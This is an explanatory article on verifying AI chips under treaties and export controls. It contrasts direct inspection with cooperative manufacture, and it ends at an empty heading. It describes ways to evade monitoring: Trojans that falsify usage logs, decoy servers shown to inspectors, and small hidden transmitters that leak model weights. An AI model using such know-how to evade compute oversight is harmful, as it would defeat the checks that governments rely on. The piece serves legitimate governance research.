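# Which AI hardware outsiders can verify directly and which must be built in cooperation with the manufacturer

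## Why anyone needs to check a chip, and how chips are made

AI hardware verification means establishing what a piece of computing equipment is and what it does, so that a government or another body can enforce a rule about AI. The rule may be an export control, which limits who can buy advanced chips, or a treaty that limits what anyone may do with them. The inspector usually had no part in making the equipment and has some reason to distrust its owner. Ordinary inspection is enough to check much of this equipment. It may not be enough for the most advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models, because their circuits are too small and too numerous for an outsider to examine.

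Suppose two rival states agree not to train any AI model above a certain size. One of them operates a data centre with a hundred thousand AI chips and declares that the chips only run existing models for customers. The other state has to decide whether to believe this. Satellite pictures show the building and its cooling equipment, and may give a fair idea of how much power it draws. But the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work, and the two look alike from above.

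*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit large-scale training and require states to switch off AI hardware whenever the available methods could not give enough assurance about its use. On-site inspectors, or another approved mechanism, would then check continually that it stayed off. Data centres whose use could not be verified would therefore sit idle and earn nothing. If states doubt that compliance can be verified, there may be no treaty at all. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. They also suggest that if the United States could check how buyers use exported chips, it might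 not need to ban sales to whole countries.

The literature calls the two parties the Prover and the Verifier. The Prover owns or operates the hardware and wants to show that it complies with a rule. The Verifier checks the Prover's claims instead of trusting them. In a treaty between equals, each state is both a Prover and a Verifier.

### Why the checking starts with hardware

Developers need data, algorithms and computing hardware ("compute") to make AI models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, argues that compute is the easiest of the three to govern. Data is easy to copy, and a state that promises to delete a dataset has almost no way to show that no copy survives. To control algorithms, a state would have to control the people who know them, and the algorithms may be among a developer's most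 sensitive information.

Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. The rest belong to owners in China, smaller companies and unknown holders. If a Prover can show that a chip did permitted work all month, that chip did nothing else in that time. Because the stock is finite, each chip the Prover accounts for in this way leaves one fewer for a secret project.

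The bookkeeping has gaps, as Harack and colleagues acknowledge. A state could manufacture chips in secret, and the best consumer graphics cards come close to AI chips in capability. The accounts themselves may also be unreliable. Several verification schemes depend on attestations, which are signed statements that some AI chips can produce about their identity or the software they are running. An attestation is only as reliable as the circuit that produces it. If someone has altered the circuit, a false statement may carry a valid signature, so verifying a treaty can require checking the chips themselves.

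### What a chip consists of

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a digital chip is a very large number of transistors wired together. Designers usually assemble a chip from standard cells rather than drawing each transistor individually. Standard cells are small, ready-made circuit blocks that each perform one elementary function. For example, an inverter turns a 1 into a 0, and an XOR gate outputs a 1 only when its two inputs differ. A large chip contains many millions of cells, but only a few hundred or a few thousand types.

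The factory builds the chip in layers. The transistors are at the bottom, in and just above the silicon. Above them are several levels of metal wiring, with tiny vertical connections called vias between levels. Anyone trying to work out what the circuit does needs to know both which cells it contains and how the wires connect them.

Engineers call each generation of manufacturing process a node and name it by a length, such as 28 or 3 nanometres. The length once matched a real dimension of the transistor. It is now mostly a label, though a smaller number still means a newer process and a denser chip. Leading-edge chips come from the newest nodes. Older nodes, many still in heavy use, are called trailing nodes.

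NVIDIA's Rubin GPU shows the scale of current chips. Lee (2026), in *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*, reported in August that the platform built around it was entering deployment. NVIDIA says the GPU has 336 billion transistors, up from 208 billion in the previous generation, Blackwell. The transistors sit on two dies, which are single pieces of silicon. According to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026), each die is made with a 3-nanometre process and measures around 800 square millimetres, about the largest that a factory can make. This gives a density of roughly 210 million transistors per square millimetre.

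### From design to server, and where a change could enter

A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change made to a chip's circuit during design or manufacture. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how such changes can alter the chip's logic, make it less reliable, or leak data through a covert channel. A Trojan can lie dormant until a specific condition triggers it, and a software update cannot remove it because it is part of the silicon. The researchers built one for Ibex, a small open processor core, by swapping standard cells, and the altered core let a program gain privileges it should not have had.

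In the treaty case, both parties have reason to fear a compromised chip. The Prover might arrange for a chip that reports permitted work while training a forbidden model. The Verifier, if it has influence over a supplier, might arrange for one that leaks the Prover's models or military data. Either would need access to the chip at some point on its long route to the data centre.

Chip production begins at a design house, a company such as NVIDIA that designs chips and pays others to manufacture them. Its engineers describe the circuit in a specialised programming language, and design software from outside vendors translates this into standard cells. The engineers also buy some finished blocks from third parties. A Trojan could therefore come from a disloyal employee, compromised design software, or a purchased block. In the last two cases, the design house might unknowingly pass it on.

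Software then places each cell and routes the wires. This produces the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, which the design house sends to the factory as a file. The transfer is a weak point. Dorschel and colleagues consider an attacker who intercepts the file, or breaks into the system through which the factory receives it, and replaces one standard cell with another from the same library. This attacker needs no accomplices, because the factory makes the altered chip by its normal procedure.

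The factory, or foundry, makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones. The foundry turns a chip's layout into a set of masks, which work somewhat like stencils, and lithography machines use these to print the pattern of each layer onto a silicon wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines for the finest patterns. A rogue engineer could tamper with a mask or, more subtly, change the doping, the small quantities of other elements that determine how a region of silicon conducts. Changing the doping can alter what a transistor does without altering the shapes on the chip. A foundry that was malicious as a whole could do nearly anything, and Dorschel and colleagues say that no practical defence exists against an attacker without limits. They therefore restrict their study to exchanged cells, and other claims that a method "detects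 Trojans" may also cover only some kinds of tampering.

After the foundry makes the bare dies, a company packages them, mounting them together with their memory to form the component that buyers think of as the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* follows the route of a Blackwell GPU. TSMC makes some of the dies in Arizona and sends all of those about 7,000 miles to Taiwan, where it places two dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base of silicon. The memory comes from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron, the only firms that produce it. An attacker could substitute a whole die during packaging, even if the design was sound and the foundry followed it.

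Last, companies such as Foxconn and Wistron mount the packaged chips on boards and assemble the boards into servers and racks. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs. NVIDIA counts 220 trillion transistors in the rack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), and the GPUs account for only about 24 trillion of these. Most of the rest must be in the memory, general-purpose processors and networking chips, any of which could also matter to a Verifier. At this stage someone could add a component that does not belong, such as a small transmitter. Harack and colleagues point out that communications hardware keeps shrinking, which makes such additions harder to rule out. Still, a server is easier to inspect than a die because it can be taken apart with a screwdriver.

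*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys the threats from design through manufacture and concludes that no single technique protects sufficiently against them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives that conclusion as a reason for designing a monitoring system in which the two parties never have to trust the same processor.

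### Why absence is hard to prove

A Prover can usually show that something exists by producing it. A state can demonstrate an AI capability, for example, or detonate a nuclear weapon. Harack and colleagues contrast this with negative claims, for which the Prover has to offer evidence about every place the thing might be. It is easy to show that a data centre contains the chips on a list, but much harder to show that nothing in it can send data out by another route or that the chips contain no Trojan.

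A Verifier can establish that a chip multiplies numbers correctly at a certain speed by giving it numbers to multiply. But a Trojan might activate only when the chip receives one particular 64-bit value. There are 2^64 such values, about 18 billion billion, so a tester who tried a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all. If the trigger were two such values in succession, trying every pair would take 2^64 times as long. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the Trojan, so passing the tests would be very weak evidence that the chip had none. The alternative is to examine the circuit itself, and the Verifier would have to check all of it because a small change could be anywhere among the 336 billion transistors.

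Other fields have ways of managing this problem, and Harack and colleagues expect them to partly carry over to AI. Inspectors work from declarations, which replace a vague denial with a list of specific claims. They use other means, including intelligence, to look for anything the declarations omit. They also sample records. If a fraction *p* of a Prover's records is false and the Verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a Prover who had falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there were in total.

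This kind of sampling works when cheating has to be widespread to be worthwhile. A state that wants to train a large model in secret needs many chips for a long time, so it has to falsify many records. Sampling works badly when one altered part is enough. For example, Harack and colleagues note that a single modified device inside a protected group of chips might give an outsider access to the whole group's sensitive data. A Verifier therefore has to know which of these two dangers it faces before deciding how thoroughly to check.

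Harack and colleagues concluded that a Verifier can check some hardware, including simple chips from much older nodes, directly by examining the finished product. They knew of no method for checking leading-edge chips that would leave them working, so trust in these chips would have to come from cooperative creation. The Prover and Verifier would either design and build the chip together or both check its design and manufacture as the work went on, and the manufacturer would have to give them access to that work.

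## What direct verification and cooperative creation mean

Direct verification means confirming a claim about finished hardware by examining the hardware itself, without relying on knowledge of how it was made. An inspector who opens a server and counts eight GPUs has directly verified that it holds eight, no matter who assembled it. Cooperative creation means designing and making hardware with the manufacturer's participation so that a Verifier can trust it afterwards. The Verifier then trusts the finished chip because of what its own engineers saw of the design and manufacture.

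The terms come from Harack and colleagues, who also use "direct verification" in an unrelated, institutional sense. In that sense, a state or an international body carries out its own inspections of another state instead of relying on that state's domestic regulator. In the hardware sense, a domestic regulator can verify a server just as directly as a foreign inspector can.

Some checks combine direct verification with cooperation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for adding verification mechanisms to AI hardware, suggests taking apart a sample of existing components and comparing them with the manufacturer's design documents. The examination is direct, but it relies on documents from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer designed a backdoor into the chip, the chip will still match the documents. Baker and colleagues therefore say that a Verifier who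 distrusts the designer has to establish both that the chip matches its claimed design and that the design has no backdoor.

*COVERT* (2026), a study of Trojan detection in off-the-shelf processors, reports that existing detection methods assume a Trojan-free reference to compare against, access to the design, or a design modified to make checking easier. Someone who buys a finished processor has none of these. So a Verifier looking for hidden functions may need the manufacturer's help even when it starts from the finished product.

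### Two reasons for needing the manufacturer

A chip may lack a function that the Verifier wants, or it may contain one that the Verifier fears. These problems require different kinds of help, though writers on AI verification often discuss them together.

A missing function is the simpler problem. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the part of the AI model they hold in memory, so that inspectors could later work out which training runs a chip had taken part in. This requires firmware (the low-level software built into a device) that saves the copies, and hardware that can attest to the firmware. If a chip has neither, inspectors will find no record, however long they study it. Shavit noted that many of the AI chips already sold lacked the necessary security features and that it might be impossible to add them.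 New chips could include these features, but Harack and colleagues expect new chips to take at least a few years to replace the old ones.

The worry is that a device contains a hardware Trojan or an undocumented feature. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) gives a real example, the Rosenbridge backdoor, which researchers discovered in a VIA Technologies C3 processor.

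A manufacturer can supply a missing function without showing anyone how it works, but to help rule out a hidden function, it has to open up its design and probably its production. Adding a function can also make hidden ones harder to rule out, because a new key or log is another circuit that might not do what the manufacturer says. NVIDIA's H100, for example, already has a private key in its hardware and supports confidential computing, which is meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's operator. A Verifier who trusts the supply chain could make good use of both features, but one who suspects the designer or the foundry would need further evidence before relying on either.

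### Consent, location and manufacture

"Cooperative" has another meaning in the distinction between unilateral and cooperative verification. Verification is unilateral if a state can do it without the other side's participation, for example with satellites or spies, and cooperative if the Prover takes an active part. Direct verification is usually cooperative in this sense, because an inspector cannot open a server unless the Prover lets her into the building. But she does not need the help of the chip's manufacturer, which may be a different company in a different country.

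Suppose a Chinese data centre uses NVIDIA GPUs. The Chinese government could admit foreign inspectors, but it could not give them TSMC's production records. A state could also buy the same model of GPU on the open market and dismantle it without anyone's permission, but it would learn for certain only about the GPU it bought.

Verification mechanisms can also be divided into on-chip mechanisms, which are part of the AI chip, and off-chip mechanisms, which are separate devices such as network taps and power meters. On-chip mechanisms are more likely to need cooperative creation, though the match is not exact. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a separate processor used only for verification can be much slower than the AI chip beside it, so it could be an older and simpler chip, which is easier to examine. The paper estimates that adding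 such a processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure, to existing chips or servers would take one to three years.

But off-chip devices can contain Trojans too. Baker and colleagues suggest that rival states might develop their network taps and sensors jointly, oversee the manufacturing, and scan the finished devices. This would be cooperative creation. By contrast, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that could in principle consist entirely of off-the-shelf components attached to existing AI hardware. It would not require a new chip design, but the site would need strict physical security.

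### The argument for cooperative creation

Harack and colleagues argue that confidence in working leading-edge chips must come from how people designed and made them. They say that no known technique can image such a chip completely without destroying it, and a state cannot use the chips it destroys. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a state that destroys some of its chips cannot be certain about the others. New evidence could change any step of this argument.

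The premise about imaging describes the state of the art in 2025, and a single successful demonstration would overturn it. The demonstration would have to image a whole leading-edge chip, with tens of billions of transistors and dozens of layers, in enough detail to expose one altered cell, and leave the chip in working order. Even a complete image of the visible shapes might not be enough, because Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells with opposite functions that look the same in electron-microscope images taken from the back of the chip.

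The weak point in this step is the assumption that the Verifier must either image everything or destroy the chip. An examination might remove some material and leave the circuit running. Or the Verifier might need to see only one part, such as the root of trust, the small area that holds the chip's secret keys. Baker and colleagues mention limiting a scan to such a component, though as a way to speed up destructive examination. They also warn that the root of trust could be a decoy, so the Verifier would have to confirm that the rest of the chip uses it. To refute this step, someone would have to show that a partial examination can leave a chip working and still support a conclusion about the whole chip.

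The premise about identical chips needs some interpretation, because manufacturing leaves small random differences between chips even when nobody has tampered with them. The Verifier wants to know whether two chips contain the same circuit. *COVERT* mentions earlier research that grouped chips by their power consumption to pick out suspicious ones without a clean reference. Such a method would defeat the premise if it passed a sufficiently hard blind test. The testers would secretly change a few cells in some chips from a leading-edge batch, and the method would have to find every altered chip without rejecting many sound ones. A dormant Trojan would probably be the hardest case, since it may have almost no effect on the chip until something triggers it.

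Even if all these premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the Verifier has to trust the leading-edge chip. Harack and colleagues say that a verification proposal must either solve the problem of cooperative production or keep leading-edge chips outside the "trust boundary", the part of the system that has to be trustworthy for the scheme to work. The Verifier could treat the AI chips as untrusted and put older chips inside the boundary, though this would probably reduce performance. A successful trial of such a system would not refute the premises, but it would make the conclusion much less important.

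The argument also works by ruling out other sources of trust, which does not show that cooperative creation would succeed. Ilhan and colleagues found no single technique that sufficiently protects chip manufacturing, and Harack and colleagues themselves doubt that leading companies would expose their trade secrets. Some claims may have no workable method of verification, and an agreement would then have to do without those claims.

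It is unclear exactly which chips the argument applies to. Many chips fall between the single-layer ones from much older nodes, which can be imaged reliably, and the leading edge. Harack and colleagues leave the practical limits of checking finished chips for future work.

### Why the claim matters as much as the chip

"Directly verifiable hardware" is convenient shorthand for hardware about which outsiders can directly verify a particular claim. No piece of hardware is verifiable in every respect. For example, an inspector can confirm by looking that a GPU is in the room, but not that it is free of Trojans.

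The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses this difference. Inspectors can check that an unverifiable chip stays switched off without trusting its circuit, because a chip without power cannot compute, even if its designer hid something in it.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) called for a map of the properties that people verify for different AI chips, and of the assumptions behind each verification. A rough map for the present question might look like this:

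| Claim | Server or rack | Simple chip from an old node | Leading-edge AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Presence:** it is here | Direct, by a visit or video | Direct, by opening the server | Direct, by opening the server |
| **Identity:** it is the unit on the register | Direct, from labels, seals and photographs | Direct, from marks on the package | Direct for the package; electronic proof needs a key in the chip |
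| **Wiring:** it has only the declared connections | Direct, by tracing the cables | Direct outside the package; inside, by imaging the simplest chips | Direct outside the package; no known method for the whole inside of a working chip |
| **Performance:** it runs at the declared speed | Direct as a minimum, by running test programs | Direct as a minimum; as a maximum, by examining the circuit | Direct as a minimum; only approximate as a maximum if the chip is to survive |
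| **Function:** it does what it should | Direct for the cases tested | Direct for the cases tested | Direct for the cases tested |
| **Absence:** it has no hidden functions | Direct for added parts, but each chip needs its own check | Direct for the simplest chips | No known direct method for a working chip; needs cooperative creation |

Whether a Verifier needs the manufacturer can depend on the method as well as the claim being checked. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspection as established but invasive, and checking a chip's location by response delay as novel but not invasive. In the second method, trusted servers at known places measure how quickly the chip replies to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. But the Verifier has to know that the reply came from the right chip,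 which normally requires a secret key that nobody has copied. A Verifier who sends an inspector doesn't need the key, and so doesn't need the manufacturer. Harack and colleagues say that adhesive glitter and photographs might be enough to identify each chip in a register that relies on occasional visits.

The performance row contains two claims, that a chip is at least as fast as its owner says and that it is no faster. A test program can verify the first. The second matters under a treaty that limits computing power, because the owner then has a reason to understate the speed. It is hard to verify for the same reason as other claims of absence, and no test program can show that the chip lacks a faster mode. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a new chip with known ones to get an approximate figure. For an exact one, the Verifier would scan the circuit to find how many operations it can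 perform per clock cycle, and measure the clock speed separately. For a leading-edge chip, this means delayering, or removing the layers one at a time, which destroys the chip.

Old chips are not always easy to verify. Dorschel and colleagues examined nodes from 90 to 28 nanometres and found cells at every node that looked alike but had different functions, with the problem worst at 28. The last row of the table therefore limits direct verification to the simplest chips.

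The methods also differ in how ready they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable today, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also discusses a four-level scheme for auditing AI, whose highest level includes destructive testing of hardware samples. Its designers did not consider the highest levels feasible yet.

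### How many chips a cheat has to alter

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and can do. Hardware verification depends heavily on whether the attacker has to alter many chips or only one.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 AI chips, each of which keeps a log of its work. The Prover wants to use 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run, and alters the logging circuit in each of those 10,000. The Verifier picks 50 chips at random from the data centre and takes them apart. If the examination always recognises an altered circuit, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5 per cent. If it misses half of the altered circuits, the chance is still about 92 per cent. The 50 destroyed chips would cost $1.5 million at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100.

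These odds may be good enough to prevent cheating altogether. Shavit, who proposed inspecting a random sample of chips, treats the Prover as a "covert adversary", one that will break the rules only if it can still appear to be complying. The Verifier only has to show that large numbers of chips are unlikely to have been altered, not that any two are identical.

Now suppose one altered chip is enough. A sample of 50 has a one in 2,000 chance of including it. To have a 95 per cent chance, the Verifier would have to destroy 95,000 of the 100,000 chips, at a cost of $2.85 billion, leaving only 5,000 to regulate. Harack and colleagues' argument is strongest in this case. If the altered chip leaks data, as in their example of a single device that lets an outsider into a protected group, deterrence may also be less effective, because finding the device later does not recover the data.

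The two parties to a treaty may face different threats. A Verifier that cares only about very large training runs can tolerate a few compromised chips, since they could not do much forbidden work by themselves, but the Prover may be unable to tolerate even one monitoring device that leaks its models. Random sampling could satisfy the Verifier, while the Prover would still have good reason to demand a role in making the device.

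Where the attacker intervenes in the supply chain also matters. Someone who changes the layout before the foundry makes its masks will alter every chip produced from them, so Harack and colleagues' worry about chips that are not identical does not arise. Destroying one chip to examine it could be enough, provided that the examiner could recognise the Trojan and had a trustworthy design to compare the chip with. An attacker who swaps a few dies during packaging leaves the rest of the batch clean, so sampling would probably miss the swapped ones.

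The design of the monitoring system affects how many devices a cheat has to alter. If every AI chip keeps its own log, a Prover might have to corrupt thousands of them. If one gateway records all the traffic leaving the data centre, corrupting the gateway might be enough. Cankaya and colleagues propose such a gateway, but they use passive optical splitters, which divide a light signal without processing it, so that each side can observe what the other side's components send. Harack and colleagues suggest adding independent measurements of power use, heat or sound, each with its own root of trust. The Prover would then have to falsify several records consistently instead of altering a single chip.

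## What inspectors can check on equipment as it stands

A Verifier can establish a lot about AI hardware without the manufacturers' help. Smaller objects are harder to check, so it makes sense to start an inspection with the building.

### Buildings and power

Cooling equipment distinguishes a large data centre from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how it becomes less distinctive at smaller sites, measuring size in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one NVIDIA H100 chip). A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat from a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Few commercial buildings that small have cooling towers, so one that does looks odd from above. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container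 with ordinary air-conditioning units. In a test they cite, a data-centre classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

Electricity records can also give a Verifier reason to ask about a site, by showing that something there uses 10 megawatts without a break. Steady use does not prove that the site is a data centre, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw nearly the same power day and night. The records cannot show what the chips are computing, and Harack and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably identify the work even from detailed power readings taken inside a data centre.

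These methods are too coarse for some proposed rules. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would begin monitoring at 16 H100s, far fewer than a satellite could reveal. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that an owner could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors learn nothing about undeclared buildings by examining declared ones, however carefully. In Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme partly because it had at first relied on inspecting individual facilities.

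### Counting and identifying the chips

Inside the building, inspectors need a list to check against. In nuclear safeguards, states provide this list by declaring the amount and location of their nuclear material. Inspectors then take measurements, check the layout of facilities and keep them under surveillance (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). The equivalent for AI is a chip registry, which records each chip's identifier, owner and usually its location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that states could set one up in less than a year.

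The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, has licence applications and export filings. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, these records show what companies shipped over time, not which chips are in a particular hall today. A registry of chip locations would solve this, but an army that depends on its AI chips may not want a rival to know where they all are.

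The simplest identifier is a serial number. An inspector can read it in seconds, but anyone can print a copy. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators had already shipped the real servers and set out non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers for the inspectors. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes from the case that inspectors should check the identity of the people who meet them, look for disturbed labels and make sure the equipment works.

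A glitter seal helps an inspector tell whether equipment has been opened or swapped. The inspector spreads transparent glue containing glitter over a screw or across the edge of a lid, and photographs it when it has dried. The flakes settle in a random pattern that is extremely difficult to reproduce, and opening the lid breaks it. On the next visit, the inspector takes another photograph and compares the two. If they match, this is very probably the same unit and nobody has opened it where it was sealed. The seal doesn't show what was inside when it was applied, so the inspector has to check the contents before sealing the unit.

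The inspector also has to establish which model of chip she is looking at. She can run the same test program on the declared chip and on a reference chip that the Verifier bought independently, then compare their speed and power consumption. A dummy will fail at once, and an older chip with a new label will be too slow. A faster chip that someone has deliberately slowed down may pass. The server's power supply and cooling system limit how fast such a chip could run, but she can estimate that limit only roughly because newer chips do more work per watt.

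Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposed a hardware inspection for weapons rather than data centres. If a treaty required a human to decide when a drone fires, an inspector would open the subsystem that releases the weapons and look for AI chips. If the subsystem has none and is not connected to another that might contain AI, then AI probably does not control it. Mittelsteadt calls the method blunt and recommends it as a first pass. It could miss AI running on ordinary processors, which may be fast enough for a small drone, and the inspector needs some way to recognise an AI chip. Both problems matter less in a data centre, where most servers are standard products and a large training run needs thousands of chips.

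### Cables and circuit boards

An inspector can follow a cable from one port to another and compare the route with the Prover's network diagram. In a large hall she might check only a sample of the internal cables, but she should check every cable that leaves the room. These checks show how data can travel by wire or fibre, but seeing what data the cables carry requires network taps (devices that copy or record traffic).

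Inspectors may be able to verify compliance with some rules by checking only the wiring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into groups, or pods, of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each pod and only slow ones to the outside. When several pods train one model together by the usual method, they must repeatedly exchange gradients, the corrections each pod has calculated for the model's parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the gradients come to 200 gigabytes. Sending them once over a link of one gigabit per second would take about 27 minutes, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges. A million words of text would cross the same link in about a twentieth of a second. The pod could therefore answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run spread over many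 pods.

Inspectors and cameras could check this arrangement without seeing any of the Prover's code. However, a link slow enough to prevent training might also be too slow for images and video. Researchers may also find ways to train models with much less communication, which would require a lower speed limit.

Circuit boards take more work to inspect. The inspector can remove the server's lid, photograph the board and compare it with a board of the same model from another source. An extra component should stand out. X-ray machines, which electronics factories already use to check soldering, can show connections and parts hidden beneath a chip. A match shows that nobody has altered this board, but if the manufacturer put an unwanted component on every board, the reference board will have it too. Neither method shows what the circuits inside each chip do.

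### Parts simple enough to check completely

The passive optical splitters that Cankaya and colleagues use in their monitoring gateway have no processor, memory or power supply. To check one, an inspector sends light of known strength into it and measures how much comes out of each branch. She should also X-ray the casings or open a few of them, because a casing large enough for a splitter may also have room for electronics.

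An inspector can check a power meter by connecting it to a known load and comparing its reading with one from her own instrument. But most modern meters also contain a small chip that converts the measurement into digital data, and this chip could later falsify the readings. An analog sensor is therefore only as easy to verify as the electronics that process its signal. Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors among the things that someone still has to design or find among existing products.

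Single-layer chips from much older nodes are also simple enough to check by imaging. Harack and colleagues cite Ken Shirriff's study of individual gates in Intel's Pentium processor as evidence that this is reliable. The original Pentium, from 1993, had about 3.1 million transistors, and NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has more than 100,000 times as many. The Pentium is not a very good example of a single-layer chip, because it had three layers of metal wiring, which hide much of what lies beneath. Shirriff's study does show that one person can make sense of a circuit from that period. Examining a chip this way normally means opening its package and often removing material, so it suits samples better than chips in use.

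### Seals, cameras and doors

An inspection shows what equipment was in the hall on one day. The findings remain useful only if the Verifier knows whether anyone has changed the equipment since.

Seals on the servers provide some of this assurance, and monitoring the entrances provides more, because AI servers are bulky and have to come and go through doors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that ordinary fences and cameras are probably enough to stop chips from leaving unnoticed, provided that both sides can monitor them. Inside the hall, inspectors can place each camera in view of another. They can also add laser scanners, which the nuclear industry uses to detect movement around guarded objects. Anyone faking the video would then have to fool the scanners at the same time.

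Inspectors have plenty of experience with such equipment. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, reports that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as treaty parties that inspect each other directly. An AI treaty between two rivals would therefore have fewer precedents for continuous monitoring than one run by an international body.

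Harack and colleagues think tamper evidence is very difficult to achieve against a state, which could put a lot of effort into defeating a seal. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore requires guards, access controls and inspection of the wiring in addition to seals.

Routine repairs are also a problem, because each one may break a seal and gives someone an opportunity to add or exchange a component. A study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year. At that rate, a hall with 10,000 GPUs would need about 45 replacements a year, or nearly one a week, and other parts fail as well. Harack and colleagues suggest that an inspector should be present for repairs, but say that the loss of efficiency needs further study. The Prover could reduce this loss by leaving failed chips switched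 off and doing several repairs during one visit.

### One day in a declared hall

Suppose a Prover declares a hall with 1,250 servers, each holding eight H100 GPUs. Following the procedure in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, it sends the Verifier a map of the racks, a list of serial numbers, the delivery records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The six inspectors work in pairs.

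The inspectors check the staff's identities and count the servers. Then they draw 60 servers at random, on the spot, so that the Prover cannot prepare them. Two pairs of inspectors open these servers, read the serial numbers, photograph the boards, run a short test program and apply glitter seals. If each server takes 15 minutes, this takes the two pairs seven and a half hours. A third pair traces the cables that leave the hall. It also asks the staff to switch off the declared servers one row at a time, and watches each row's power meter to see whether anything is still running. The photographs carry a time and location, and the team's report lists any discrepancies.

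If everything is in order, the team can certify the following by the evening:

- The hall contains 1,250 servers that look like the declared model and stand where the map shows them.
- The 60 open servers contained 480 GPUs with the declared markings and serial numbers, and performed like the Verifier's reference server.
- Large-scale substitution is unlikely. If one server in 20 had been a dummy, the team would have had about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one in 100 had been, the chance would have been about 45 per cent.
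- Every data cable that leaves the hall appears on the network diagram.
- No row had a large undeclared load on its power supply.
- The 60 servers now have seals, so a later team can tell whether anyone has opened them.

The team cannot certify what the GPUs computed the day before, that they contain no hidden circuits, or that the Prover has no second data hall. These gaps may not matter much for an export control that only requires the chips to stay where the buyer said they would be. Under a ban on large training runs, the Verifier would still need, after the visit, to continuously monitor how the Prover uses the chips.

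### Could a small device escape the search?

The team also could not certify that nothing in the hall sends data by radio. A transmitter can be small enough to fit inside a cable's plug, and six people cannot open every plug. A single search is also not enough, because someone could bring in a transmitter later, and Harack and colleagues mention small drones as one way to do so.

How much a small device matters depends on the claim being checked. It does little to undermine a count of the chips, because it cannot add much computing power. Large numbers of AI chips need a lot of electricity and cooling. Secret training across several sites is also difficult over a weak radio link, which, like a slow cable, carries too little data. Stealing a finished model is more practical. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 93 days to send at one megabit per second, which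 a patient spy might accept. A 256-bit secret key would take far less than a second. An ordinary inspection cannot assure the Verifier or the Prover that nothing at all has leaked.

Some precautions make hidden transmitters less useful. The Prover can line the hall with metal to block radio signals, and both sides can leave receivers running to detect any that remain. Permanent receivers are better than a search on the day of the visit because a device might transmit for only one second a month. Harack and colleagues warn that sound and staff can also carry data. They suggest putting monitored boundaries around individual pods as well as the whole data centre, so that data crossing the network would pass more than one checkpoint. The Prover will probably want to search the inspectors and stay with them throughout, since an inspector could leave a device behind.

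### How often inspectors can come

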